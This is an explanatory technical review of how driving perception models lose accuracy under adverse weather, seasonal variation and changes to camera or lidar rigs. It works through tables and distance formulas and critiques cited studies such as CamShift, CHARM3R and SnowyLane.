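In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and tested them on ACDC without adaptation. They measured mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for cars, buses, trucks and people. The table gives each detector's drop in mAP as a percentage of its score on clear BDD100K test images.

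| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.0 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 57.5 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.2 | 24.6 | 23.3 | 52.8 |
| YOLO11m | 0.0 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 53.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.0 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 50.4 |
| DETR | 3.0 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 62.9 |

Night was the hardest condition for all five, and fog had almost no effect. Mahin and colleagues set any improvement to zero, which hides that some scores rose in fog. Faster R-CNN, for example, scored 0.61 for trucks in fog and 0.48 in clear weather. Fog is unlikely to make trucks easier to see, so the Swiss test scenes were probably easier in some other way.

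The averages also hide large differences between classes. The next table shows the drop for YOLO11m in per cent, with the number of labelled objects in brackets.

| Class | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.6 (2,134) | 5.8 (7,197) | 0.0 (2,371) | 21.6 (2,000) |
| Bus | 0.0 (23) | 52.0 (200) | 58.2 (68) | 77.7 (57) |
| Truck | 0.0 (401) | 21.3 (553) | 38.1 (173) | 91.0 (22) |
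| Person | 10.2 (238) | 23.6 (1,826) | 10.0 (778) | 34.6 (829) |

Because mAP gives each class equal weight, the 79 buses and trucks in the night images count for half of the night score, although they make up less than 3 per cent of the objects. YOLO11m's score drops by 54 per cent at night across all classes, but by 27 per cent when only cars and people are counted. The figure for trucks is especially weak. Even the DeepLabv3+ model that Sakaridis and colleagues trained on night images reached an IoU of only 8.3 per cent for trucks at night, compared with more than 60 per cent in each of the other conditions. A shift from day to night cannot explain that result.

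In the study by Mahin and colleagues, the country, the streets and the camera change along with the weather, so the design does not isolate the effect of the environment, although they describe it as doing so. Swiss buses may simply look different from American ones. The good scores for buses in fog count against that explanation, but they rest on 23 buses. The study also lists 1,661 rain images without explaining the number, although the 2021 ACDC paper provides public labels for only 500.

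Labels for ACDC's clear-weather images would allow a better test. The drop in performance from clear BDD100K images to these clear Swiss images would measure the effect of changing datasets, and the further drop on adverse images from the same routes would more closely measure the effect of weather.

Mahin and colleagues also checked whether the detectors' confidence scores remained reliable. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its boxes that are correct. For YOLO11m, this error fell slightly, from 0.021 in clear weather to 0.014 at night, while the share of pedestrians that the detector found fell from 55 to 36 per cent. The error is calculated only from the boxes that a detector produces, so a pedestrian without a box does not affect it. Good calibration is therefore not evidence that a detector still finds people in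 the dark.

### Lane lines under snow

Gamerdinger and colleagues built SnowyLane in the CARLA driving simulator, so all 80,000 frames are synthetic. The roads follow the German standard for rural roads. Lane lines remain visible in light snow, but the road is completely white in heavy snow. Half of the winter frames include delineators, the white posts that mark the edge of the road.

The study scores lane detectors on 2D and 3D accuracy. 2D accuracy is the share of lane points within 5 pixels of their true position in the image. 3D accuracy measures the position on the road in metres, with a tolerance of 10 centimetres. The table below covers three lane detectors on roads with delineators, and each cell gives 2D accuracy, then 3D accuracy.

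| Trained on, then tested on | SCNN | RESA | UFLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, then summer | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.82 |
| Summer, then light snow | 0.56 / 0.47 | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.63 / 0.26 |
| Summer, then heavy snow | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.14 |
| Winter, then light snow | 0.92 / 0.06 | 0.92 / 0.06 | 0.88 / 0.18 |

Gamerdinger and colleagues write that detectors trained in summer keep high 2D accuracy in light snow while their 3D performance drops by about 90 per cent, but their table shows 2D accuracy falling by 23 to 40 per cent and 3D accuracy by 33 to 68 per cent. The written description fits the detectors trained on winter scenes much better, so the 90 per cent figure is not a reliable measure of the shift from summer to light snow.

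The two measures can still differ widely because a pixel covers more road at greater distances. SnowyLane's camera has a 110-degree field of view across 1,920 pixels, which gives a focal length f of about 672 pixels. A sideways error of e pixels at distance D then corresponds to e × D / f metres. At full resolution, a 5-pixel error is 7 centimetres at 10 metres but 37 centimetres at 50 metres. A detector that is 4 pixels off everywhere passes the 2D test at every point but fails a 10-centimetre test beyond about 17 metres.

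Neither accuracy shows directly whether the vehicle would stay in its lane, so Gamerdinger and colleagues add a lane safety metric that accounts for the sideways error and how far ahead the vehicle needs to see at its speed. In light snow, anyone choosing between the two versions of SCNN by 3D accuracy alone would pick the version with the lower safety score. The winter-trained version had a 3D accuracy of 0.06 and a safety score of 0.99, while the summer-trained version had a 3D accuracy of 0.47 and a safety score of 0.04.

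In heavy snow, UFLD kept a 2D accuracy of 0.62 even when the lines were invisible. Gamerdinger and colleagues explain that every road in the dataset has two lanes of fixed width, which the detector could learn from the summer images. On a real road with a third lane, relying on that layout could put the lines in the wrong place.

The posts offer another way to find the lane, because German rules fix their distance from the edge line. Two camera detectors trained in summer, when white posts stand out against green verges, produced lane positions with zero accuracy in snow. Lidar detectors trained on the same summer scenes kept working, with a 3D accuracy of 0.57 to 0.74 in light and heavy snow. Lidar measures the shape of a post, so a white background matters less.

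### How rain and snow change a lidar point cloud

A lidar registers a point when enough light from its pulse returns. A dry, rough surface scatters light in many directions, including back to the sensor. A film of water can reflect more of it away, so the return may be too weak to register. Drops and flakes in the air weaken the pulse further and can also send light back, which adds points where there is no object. Princeton University's *Adverse Weather Driving Datasets* describes lidar data from dense fog or snowfall as "too cluttered" for directly training a model that estimates depth.

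Simulated snowfall barely affected the lidar detectors in SnowyLane. Given the clutter in real recordings, that result needs confirmation on a real road.

Xu and colleagues measured how the loss of lidar points in rain affects detection. They trained PointPillars, a lidar detector, on the Waymo Open Dataset, which comes mainly from California and Arizona and is almost entirely dry. They then tested it on Waymo recordings from Kirkland, in which nearly all the frames are rainy. The detector's 3D AP for vehicles fell by 22 percentage points.

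The Kirkland data differed in location as well as rain, so Xu and colleagues checked that vehicle sizes were similar and tested the detector on the few dry Kirkland frames.

| Test data | Rainy frames (%) | Missing points per frame | Points per vehicle | 3D AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Dataset | 0.5 | 23,000 | 306 | 56.5 |
| Kirkland, dry | 0 | 25,100 | 304 | 56.0 |
| Kirkland, rainy | 100 | 42,800 | 222 | 34.7 |

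The score fell by half a point with the move to Kirkland in dry weather, and by another 21 points in rain. This comparison separates place from weather better than the tests on ACDC do, but the dry sample is small. Only about 400 of the Kirkland frames, or 2 per cent, are dry. A typical recording in the dataset has about 200 frames, so the dry sample amounts to two short drives.

A frame can contain at most 163,800 points. In the rain, the share of missing points rose from 15 to 26 per cent, and vehicles had 27 per cent fewer points than in the Waymo Open Dataset. Points disappear in irregular patches, so part of a car can vanish while the rest remains dense. Xu and colleagues note that deleting points at random does not reproduce this pattern well. A developer who tests a detector by evenly thinning out dry scenes may underestimate the effect of rain.

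Their method, SPG, tries to fill in the missing patches before detection. It divides the scene into small cubes called voxels. During training it hides the points in a quarter of the occupied voxels, and a network learns to predict which voxels belong to an object and where the missing points were. In use, SPG adds less than 6 per cent more points, which the detector processes along with the real ones. It generates points only in or near voxels that already contain some, so it cannot restore a distant car if rain removes every return from it.

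### One winter is one sample

Recording a full cycle of seasons takes a year, however many vehicles collect the data. More vehicles produce more frames from the same winter, which may have been unusually mild or snowy.

The effect on a safety estimate can be calculated. Suppose a detector's miss rate differs between winters with a standard deviation s, and a developer has n independent frames from each of W winters, with a variance of v between frames. The variance of the estimated long-run miss rate is then

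s² / W + v / (n × W)

Recording more frames in the same winter reduces the sampling error but not the error caused by variation between winters. If a miss rate of about 10 per cent varies between winters with a standard deviation of s = 2 percentage points, the standard error is 2.02 percentage points with 10,000 frames from one winter and 2.00 with 100,000. Spreading the original 10,000 frames over four winters reduces it to 1.04. A developer with data from only one winter cannot estimate s, and so does not know how much error the variation between winters adds.

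Recording in several cold regions at once helps somewhat, but neighbouring regions share much of the same winter. Driving in the southern hemisphere provides a second winter within the year, but it mixes a change of season with a change of country. A fog chamber can repeat fog on demand but cannot reproduce bare trees or a low sun.

Seasonal conditions also occur together. In January, snow, long nights, wet roads and heavy coats all appear in the same recordings, so a comparison with July does not show which of them caused a drop in performance. Sakaridis and colleagues avoided this problem in the ACDC dataset by allowing only one adverse condition per recording, so the dataset has no images of fog, rain or snow at night.

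YOLO11m kept 76 per cent of its clear-weather score in daytime snow and 46 per cent on nights without snow. If the two effects multiplied, it would keep about 35 per cent on a snowy night. The true figure could be lower, because headlights light up falling snow, or higher, because snow on the ground reflects street lighting. Measuring it requires recording and labelling data from snowy nights, which most places have for only a few months a year.

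## Moving or replacing the cameras

A detector can also lose accuracy in the city and weather it was trained on if the developer installs it on a different vehicle. A camera behind a van's windscreen sits higher than one behind a hatchback's, and a newer camera may have a different lens or more pixels. A camera's calibration describes its geometry with two sets of numbers. The intrinsics include its focal length in pixels and its lens distortion, and the extrinsics are its position and orientation on the vehicle.

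Public datasets show little of this variation because most were recorded with a single sensor rig. In a doctoral thesis, Pineiro Monteagudo contrasts such controlled recordings with data from the company Verizon Connect, in which camera positions and viewpoints vary.

### How a network learns the geometry of its rig

A network that reads distance from a single image has to infer it from visual cues. Two cues suit driving scenes, according to van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* One is the point where an object touches the ground. On a flat road, a camera with focal length f at height C sees the tyres of a car at distance D a certain number of pixels, y, below the horizon:

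D = f × C / y

The other cue is size, which made the pickup in the earlier example seem too close. With H as the car's height in metres and h as its height in pixels,

D = f × H / h

In recordings from one rig, f and C never change, so the network can treat them as constants and still give the right answer for every training image.

Suppose the focal length f is 1,000 pixels and the camera is 1.5 m above the road. A network that estimates distance from where an object touches the road learns that D = 1,500 / y, where D is the distance in metres and y is the number of pixels between that point and the horizon. The developer then installs the network on a vehicle whose camera is at 1.0 m. The tyres of a car 20 m away now appear 1,000 × 1.0 / 20 = 50 pixels below the horizon, so the network estimates a distance of 1,500 / 50 = 30 m. The estimate is 50 per cent too long at every distance, so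 the vehicle may brake too late.

Now suppose the network has learned to estimate distance from the size of cars 1.5 m high, again at a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and the new camera has a focal length of 1,250. A car 20 m away is 1,250 × 1.5 / 20 = 93.75 pixels high in the image. The network computes 1,000 × 1.5 / 93.75 = 16 m, which underestimates the distance by a fifth. Shrinking the images to 80 per cent of their size would correct this, because it brings the focal length back to 1,000 pixels.

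A network that uses ground contact makes the same error with the longer lens, since f appears in both formulas. Camera height appears only in the formula for ground contact, so lowering the camera would not affect a network that relied entirely on size.

Changing the camera's tilt can also cause errors in estimated distance. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, tipping the camera forward by one degree moves the scene up the image by about 17 pixels. For the camera mounted at 1.5 m, the tyres of a car 20 m away then appear 58 pixels below the horizon's original position instead of 75, and a network that calculates distance from that position places the car at 26 m.

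Van Dijk and de Croon tested MonoDepth, a network trained on KITTI that estimates the depth of every pixel. To find out which cue it uses, they pasted cars into KITTI images and changed their position and size separately. Changing only a car's size didn't affect its estimated distance. When they changed only its vertical position, the estimate changed accordingly, though it was slightly too long and varied more.

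Van Dijk and de Croon then imitated a camera tilt of two to three degrees by cropping the images at different heights. The horizon in MonoDepth's output moved by 0.71 of the true shift on average, so the network corrected for only part of the tilt. They tested one network on one dataset and leave open whether other networks behave the same way.

### Small errors in depth, large losses in AP

In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how camera height affects GUP Net, which detects objects in 3D from a single camera. They trained it on CARLA simulator images taken at car height and tested it at heights ranging from a small delivery robot's to a truck's. They scored it by 3D AP at an IoU of 0.7.

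| Change in camera height | AP, trained at car height | AP, reference trained at the new height | Mean depth error of the car-height model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 m lower | 9.5 | 71.0 | +0.53 m |
| None | 53.8 | 53.8 | +0.03 m |
| 0.76 m higher | 7.2 | 62.3 | −0.63 m |

As the ground-contact formula predicts, GUP Net overestimates distances when the camera is lower and underestimates them when it is higher, but its errors are far smaller than the formula implies. If the camera started at about 1.5 m, as in nuScenes, and dropped by 0.70 m, a model that used only ground contact would place a car 20 m away at about 37 m. GUP Net must therefore use other cues. The mean error also understates typical errors, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

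An average error of half a metre can cause a large drop in AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7. If a box for a car 4.5 m long is perfect except that it lies s metres too far forward, its IoU is (4.5 − s) / (4.5 + s), which falls below 0.7 once s exceeds 0.79 m. An error of 0.63 m is about 80% of that limit. Raising the camera lowered AP much less at an IoU threshold of 0.5, from 76.5 to 41.0.

When Kumar and colleagues gave each box its true depth, AP for the raised camera rose from 7.2 to 39.0. Giving the boxes their true sizes left AP at 7.2. By contrast, true car sizes closed most of the gap in several transfers from Germany to the United States.

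### When calibration solves the problem

A developer usually knows the new camera's calibration and can supply it to the network. In the first example, using C = 1.0 m in the formula gives the correct distance of 20 m. Like telling a model which country it is in, supplying the calibration turns a conditional shift into a covariate shift, so one rule can be right for both rigs.

The network still has to learn that rule from training data with enough different calibrations, unless the developer builds the formula into the software. If the network receives the calibration only as extra input, and the values are the same in every training image, training does not teach it to use them.

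Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023) believe their paper, *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, was the first study of varied camera viewpoints in 3D perception for driving. They tested models that draw an overhead map of the surroundings. In CARLA, they rendered 36 viewpoints of a single front camera, varying its height, tilt and direction, and trained a reference model for each. One of the tested models, Cross View Transformers, receives the camera calibration as an input. Because the simulated calibration was always identical in training, the model learned to ignore it, and a 10-degree change in tilt reduced its IoU by 17 per cent. On real recordings, where small calibration errors make the values vary, it learned to use them but still generalised poorly to new rigs.

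Klinghoffer and colleagues also trained models on images converted to the new viewpoint. According to their abstract, this recovered an average of only 14.7 per cent of the lost IoU, but according to their introduction, accuracy was the same as without a change of camera.

Kumar and colleagues got a similar result when they gave GUP Net a numerical description of the viewing ray through each pixel. For a model trained at a single camera height, this input raised AP for the higher camera only from 7.2 to 10.1.

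Building in the formula doesn't guarantee a correct distance either, because the network still has to find the contact point in the image. Kumar and colleagues tested a model that calculates depth from the ground using the correct new camera height. Their proof that this model overestimates distance when the camera rises leaves out the shift of the contact point in the image. If that shift is included, it cancels the change in height and the estimate is exact. In their experiment, however, the model overestimated distance by 0.55 m on average, probably because the network placed the contact point too close to where it would have been at the training height.

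CHARM3R averages this estimate with the ordinary one, whose error has the opposite sign. It reached an AP of 27.3 with the raised camera, nearly four times the original score but less than half the reference score.

*BEVHeight++* (2023) shows the same limit for changes of angle. It applied small random tilts to the images and gave the detectors the matching calibration, but those that estimate depth still scored below 15 per cent, even on vehicles that are easy to detect.

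### How the main detector designs use calibration

Vehicles with cameras on all sides need to combine their images into one description of the scene. Most current detectors do this in one of three ways, and each uses the cameras' calibration at a different step.

- Forward projection starts from the image. For each small patch, the network estimates how likely the object is to be at each of a range of distances. The calibration gives the direction of the ray through the patch, and the software places the image features along that ray in a grid seen from above. BEVDet uses this method, which comes from *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020).
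- Backward projection starts from the grid. For fixed points in the space around the vehicle, the software uses the calibration to calculate where each would appear in the images. The network then reads the image features near that position. BEVFormer works this way.
- Position embeddings turn the calibration into numbers that describe where in 3D space each part of an image could lie. The network receives these numbers together with the image features and has to learn what they mean. PETR is an example.

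In forward projection, the calibration gives the correct direction, but the network estimates distance from the appearance of the image, so it can make either of the errors worked out above even with a perfect calibration. Backward projection needs no separate distance estimate, but every point along a ray appears at the same pixel, so the network still has to infer which point the object occupies. With position embeddings, the network has the most to learn, and if it is trained on only one rig, it may learn to interpret the embeddings in a way that works only for that rig.

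Some designs use no calibration. *BEVSegFormer* (2022) learns how the images relate to the view from above entirely from data. Its subtitle refers to "arbitrary camera rigs", but if the cameras move, the images are the only input to such a model that reflects the change.

### CamShift: the same scenes from lower cameras

Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) compared these designs in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, a study led by Mercedes-Benz, using a dataset called CamShift. They recorded every scene in CARLA with two sets of six cameras on the same simulated vehicle. One set was placed as on an SUV and the other as on a subcompact car, with the cameras 50 cm lower, the front and rear cameras 90 cm closer together, and the left and right ones 20 cm closer. Traffic, weather, lenses and labels were identical, so only the camera positions could cause a difference.

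The table gives mAP in per cent. The last column is the average drop from the reference over both directions.

| Detector | Trained on SUV, tested on subcompact | Subcompact reference | Trained on subcompact, tested on SUV | SUV reference | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-S | 48.8 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 59.5 | 6.1 |
| BEVFormer | 50.8 | 61.1 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| BEVDet | 29.4 | 41.9 | 25.6 | 44.2 | 15.6 |
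| DETR3D | 29.7 | 46.1 | 32.0 | 51.6 | 18.0 |
| PETR | 14.9 | 43.6 | 10.2 | 46.8 | 32.7 |
| StreamPETR | 17.3 | 52.7 | 18.3 | 57.5 | 37.3 |

Embacher and colleagues report an average loss of "19.6% mAP", and of 7.2 per cent for the two versions of BEVFormer. Their scores show that both figures are percentage points. The reference scores average 52.1, so the overall relative loss is about 38 per cent. For BEVFormer it is about 12 per cent.

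Embacher and colleagues suggest that BEVFormer is robust because it always works with the same fixed grid points. DETR3D also projects points from 3D space into the images, but its score fell by 18 points, so backward projection alone can't explain BEVFormer's robustness. In DETR3D, the projected points move as the network refines its estimate of each object, and Embacher and colleagues think these refinements adapt too closely to the training rig.

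Differences in image resolution complicate the comparison, since BEVFormer and DETR3D received images of 1,600 by 900 pixels and the other detectors received images of 1,408 by 512. The ranking within each group still fits the explanation, as BEVFormer lost much less than DETR3D, and BEVDet lost less than PETR and StreamPETR.

The detectors also placed objects less accurately. When models trained on the SUV rig were tested on the subcompact rig, the average position error grew by 0.34 m, with increases of 0.51 m for PETR and about 0.15 m for the BEVFormer versions. Using earlier frames did not help. StreamPETR and the full BEVFormer, which use them, lost slightly more performance than PETR and BEVFormer-S. Converting the SUV images to the lower viewpoint before training reduced the average drop in performance.

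### Fourteen rigs in one simulator

CamShift compares only two rigs, which have the same lenses and number of cameras. Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) also varied the lenses and the number of cameras in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, a study led by Porsche. They recorded the movements of all vehicles and pedestrians in 115 simulated scenes, then replayed the scenes for 14 rigs. Nine are distinct designs for an SUV, a sports car, a fire engine and a heavy goods vehicle, with 4 to 10 cameras each. The other five are variants of the first SUV rig that change the position, orientation, field of view or number of cameras.

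Bader and colleagues trained four detectors (BEVDet, PETR, Fast-BEV and camera-only BEVFusion) on one camera rig at a time and tested them on the others. BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR failed almost completely when the field of view differed from the one used in training.

The distance formulas make this plausible. All images are 1,280 pixels wide, so a 65-degree field of view corresponds to a focal length of about 1,005 pixels, and a 90-degree field of view to 640 pixels. A network that had learned distance at 65 degrees and ignored the calibration would estimate that a car 20 m away was about 31 m away in the wider view. These detectors do receive the new calibration, but it evidently did not protect them.

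Training on several rigs gave limited protection. Bader and colleagues trained BEVFusion on scenes from six rigs, with the total kept to the size of one rig's dataset, and tested it on the other three. It scored 38, 71 and 48 per cent below detectors trained on those three rigs. Mixing rigs improved the average transfer but did not match the best results from training on a single rig. Each rig contributed only a fraction of the usual data, so the experiment doesn't show what several full datasets would achieve.

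Training on generated viewpoints looks more promising in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026), which compares models that plan a path directly from images. VR-Drive, which was trained this way, was the most robust to changes in camera tilt and height and to a one-metre shift along the vehicle. The paper's own method adds geometric knowledge from a pretrained network and doesn't generate views. It helped with tilt and height but much less with the shift.

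### A distance between rigs

Bader and colleagues also propose a number, the Rig Contrastive Distance (RigCD), to predict which transfers will be hardest. It requires only the calibration of two rigs, A and B. For camera i on rig A and camera j on rig B, the cost is

cost(i, j) = λt × difference in position + λr × difference in orientation + λf × difference in field of view

An algorithm pairs the cameras of the two rigs so that the total cost is as low as possible. If the rigs have N_A and N_B cameras, the distance is

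RigCD(A, B) = α × average cost of the pairs + (1 − α) × |N_A − N_B| / max(N_A, N_B)

Bader and colleagues fitted the weights λt, λr, λf and α separately for each detector, using the losses measured on the first SUV rig and its variants. They then ranked transfers between other rigs by RigCD and by measured loss. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.72 for BEVDet, 0.73 for BEVFusion and 0.80 for PETR, but only 0.10 for Fast-BEV.

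A developer could use such a ranking to decide which vehicles to test first, but it does not give the size of the loss. Bader and colleagues call their prediction of absolute mAP somewhat unstable.

They conclude from the weights that camera position matters most, since the position weight λt is between 2.2 and 2.4 for the three detectors with good correlations and the field-of-view weight λf is below 0.3. But a small weight can have a large effect, because the weights multiply quantities in different units. Position is in metres, and field of view appears to be in degrees. For BEVDet, moving a camera by half a metre adds 0.5 × 2.43 = 1.2 to the cost, while widening its view by 25 degrees adds 25 × 0.227 = 5.7.

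Bader and colleagues also removed one term at a time, which better tests what the ranking depends on. The table shows the resulting rank correlations.

| Detector | All terms | Without position | Without orientation | Without field of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| BEVFusion | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| PETR | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Fast-BEV | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

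The ranking depends mainly on field of view for BEVDet and BEVFusion, and on position only for PETR. Fast-BEV's weights are all exactly 1.000, which suggests that the fitting procedure never moved from its starting values. When Bader and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all four detectors, its correlation rose to 0.59.

The detectors behind these losses are weak. The best, BEVFusion, had an average mAP of only 0.163 even on the rig it was trained on, or 16.3 on the scale of the CamShift table. BEVDet scored 15.5, compared with 42 to 44 on CamShift. The object classes differ, and so does the amount of training data, with at most 80 scenes here and 700 in CamShift. A detector trained on so few scenes may react to a new rig differently from one good enough to deploy. The relative losses in the main experiment are also measured against each detector's score on its own rig, so they include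 any difference in difficulty between the rigs.

### Tests on real vehicles

CamShift, the Porsche benchmark and the height tests by Kumar and by Klinghoffer all use the CARLA simulator, so they share its simplified images and traffic. Tests on real recordings exist, but they change other things besides the camera rig.

Kumar and colleagues trained GUP Net on nuScenes, whose front camera is 1.51 m above the ground, and tested it on recordings from a robot with a camera at 0.75 m. Its AP for cars at an IoU of 0.5 was 0.02, compared with 28.6 for a detector trained on the robot's data. CHARM3R, their method for handling changes in camera height, raised AP only from 0.02 to 0.30. The robot also had a different camera and drove around a university campus in Texas, so the results don't show how much of the loss is due to height.

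*Towards Domain Generalization for Multi-view 3D Object Detection in Bird-Eye-View* (2023) gives indirect evidence about moving cameras from transfers between road datasets. It randomly changed the camera angle of nuScenes images during training. Random turns to the left and right consistently helped on Waymo, where the cameras point in different directions from those in nuScenes. Random tilt helped most on Lyft, possibly because its cameras are mounted at a different height.

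### Lenses, image sensors and image processing

RigCD treats two cameras with the same position, orientation and field of view as identical, although their images may look different. One camera's lens may distort the edges of the image, its sensor may produce more noise in the dark, and its processing software may render colours and shadows differently. Bader and colleagues list these among the effects their benchmark leaves out.

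The distance formulas assume a lens that keeps straight lines straight, and a fisheye lens bends them. Software can straighten the image first, but *DaF-BEVSeg* (2024) points out that this stretches objects, adds artefacts and loses part of the field of view.

The closest evidence on changes in sensors and processing comes from artificially degraded images. Xie et al. (2023), in *Benchmarking Bird's Eye View Detection Robustness to Real-World Corruptions*, tested detectors on nuScenes images with degradations such as motion blur and fewer colour levels. Detectors that scored higher on clean images also tended to score higher on degraded ones, but their relative losses varied considerably. Designs that don't estimate depth were potentially more robust, which agrees with BEVFormer's result on CamShift. In a later study of 33 models, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness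 in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) found that using a long run of earlier frames also made models more robust. It did not do so on CamShift, so robustness to poor images may not carry over to a new camera position.

In the experiments on MonoDepth, removing all colour raised the average relative error of its distance estimates only from 0.124 to 0.130. Painting every object in the average colour of its class, which also removes texture and contrast within objects, raised the error to 0.244. MonoDepth failed to detect a pasted fridge until van Dijk and de Croon added a dark shadow beneath it. A camera that brightens shadows might therefore affect distance estimates more than one that shifts colours, although they did not test this.

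None of these tests replaces one real camera with another. A developer could test this by mounting the old and new cameras on the same vehicle and recording the same drives with both. The same labelled 3D boxes would apply to both recordings, except for objects visible to only one set of cameras, so little extra labelling would be needed. Embacher and colleagues found no public dataset with two complete camera rigs at different heights on one vehicle. The closest they found, WayveScenes101, has only one additional camera, which faces forward.

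## Moving or replacing the lidar

A new lidar changes how many points land on each object and which of its surfaces they reach. A detector trained on cars with hundreds of points each may not recognise a car with only six. Because a lidar measures distance directly, replacing it does not make every car seem too close, as changing a camera lens can.

### What the detector receives

The lidars in most public driving datasets rotate and send out a fixed number of beams, each at its own vertical angle, so the points form rings around the vehicle. For each point, the detector receives a position and usually an intensity, which measures how much light came back. A solid-state lidar has no rotating head, covers only part of the area around the vehicle and often scans in a different pattern. The dataset *CMD* includes a 32-beam, a 128-beam and a solid-state lidar so that researchers can test detectors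 on different types of lidar.

The same intensity value can mean different things on two lidars because each dataset encodes it with its own proprietary function. *MDT3D* (Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2023) left intensity out for this reason when training detectors on several datasets. Wavelength also affects intensity. Automotive lidars mostly use wavelengths of about 905 or 1,550 nanometres, and water absorbs the longer one more strongly, so a wet surface may return less of it. None of the experiments below isolates this effect.

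The table compares the lidars in four datasets, using figures from Soum-Fontez and colleagues. ONCE comes from Chinese cities. The average spacing is the vertical field of view divided by the number of gaps between beams.

| Dataset | Beams | Vertical field of view | Average spacing | Points per beam | Points per car | Points per pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 64 | 26.8° | 0.43° | 1,863 | 253 | 155 |
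| ONCE | 40 | 40.0° | 1.03° | 1,593 | 424 | 51 |
| nuScenes | 32 | 40.0° | 1.29° | 1,084 | 108 | 12 |
| Waymo | 64 | 20.0° | 0.32° | 2,258 | 530 (all vehicles) | 91 |

Cars in ONCE have more points than cars in KITTI, although the ONCE lidar has fewer beams. Soum-Fontez and colleagues explain that traffic is closer to the sensor in ONCE's narrow Chinese streets than in KITTI's German suburbs. Moving to a different city can therefore change the number of points on a car even if the lidar stays the same.

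### How many beams cross an object

At distance Z, two neighbouring beams with an angle d between them are Z × tan d apart. An object of height H is therefore crossed by about

N = H / (Z × tan d)

beams. For a car 1.5 m high at 50 m, a spacing of 0.43 degrees gives 1.5 / 0.375, or four beams. A spacing of 1.33 degrees, close to that of the nuScenes lidar, gives 1.5 / 1.16, or about one. Halving the number of beams from 64 to 32 thus leaves only a third as many on the car, because the 32 beams also cover a wider angle.

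The points within each nuScenes beam are also further apart. At the average densities in the table, the rear of a 1.8 m wide car 50 m away receives about 11 points from each KITTI beam and 6 from each nuScenes beam. Across all beams, the detector gets roughly 43 points from KITTI and 6 from nuScenes.

Many newer lidars space their beams unevenly, so the beam count on the data sheet can be misleading. *MR-LiDAR* (Cui, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared four roadside lidars in Chengdu, each on the same 1.5 m bracket, as the same kinds of vehicle drove past. The 80-beam and 128-beam models recorded almost the same number of points on a car. Both have 77 beams below the horizon at nearly the same angles, and the 128-beam model's 48 extra beams all point above the horizon.

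The 80-beam lidar concentrates its beams at the angles where road users appear. It put 43 beams on a car at 20 m, 21 at 40 m and 10 at 80 m. If the same 80 beams had been evenly spaced, 14, 7 and 4 would have hit the car, which agrees with the formula. For a lidar with uneven spacing, d has to be the spacing at the object's angle, not the average spacing.

Cui and colleagues found that annotators needed about 40 points to place a box reliably from a single frame. The 16-beam lidar recorded that many points on a car only up to about 20 m away, while the 128-beam lidar still did at more than 80 m. A bicycle at 20 m had about as many points as a car at 40 m. Median point counts by day and night were within 4 per cent of each other.

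### Mounting height and blind zones

A lidar cannot see the ground directly below it. If its lowest beam points down at an angle θ and it sits at height h, the blind zone has a radius of

r = h / tan θ

For the 128-beam lidar, whose lowest beam points 24.85 degrees down (θ), Cui and colleagues calculated a blind zone of 3.24 m at a mounting height of 1.5 m and 5.40 m at 2.5 m. On a bus roof 3.4 m high, the same lidar would have a blind zone of 7.3 m, or more if the roof blocks the lowest beams. The beams would first reach the top of a 1.8 m pedestrian's head at (3.4 − 1.8) / tan θ, or about 3.5 m, and would reach the rest of the body only at greater distances.

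Raising the lidar also has the advantage of leaving less ground hidden behind vehicles, because its beams pass over them at a steeper angle. When Cui and colleagues raised the lidar from 1.5 to 2.5 m in one scene, the hidden strip behind a car shrank from 10.0 m to 4.6 m. The number of points on distant cars hardly changed, while nearby cars received fewer.

Changing the lidar's height also shifts the vertical coordinate of every point if the software measures positions from the sensor. A developer can correct this by measuring from the ground, but this does not restore surfaces that the beams no longer reach. The lidar position and angle entered in the software must also be accurate. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a competition with a track for lidar positions absent from the training data, warns that small calibration errors systematically bias the locations of objects. A sideways error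 of one degree in the lidar's angle shifts the measured position of a car 50 m away by 87 cm.

Several lidars can cover each other's blind zones, and developers usually merge their points into one cloud. A detector trained on this merged cloud may depend on where the lidars are mounted, because each arrangement leaves different gaps and overlaps.

### Two sensor rigs on Japanese roads

The transfers between public datasets change the country and the labelling rules along with the lidar. In *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025), Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita of TIER IV, a self-driving software company, kept the country and the labelling rules the same. They recorded data with two kinds of vehicle in the same region of Japan.

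The robotaxi has a 128-beam lidar on the roof and several 16-beam units around it. On a bus, a single roof lidar would leave large blind spots along the sides and at the rear, so the robobus has 40-beam and 64-beam units at the front, rear and front corners. The team labelled about 21,000 robotaxi frames and 13,000 robobus frames with the same five classes. They trained CenterPoint, which finds the centre of each object in a view from above and then estimates its box. Their mAP follows the nuScenes benchmark, which counts a box as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre, so errors in size do not lower the mAP.

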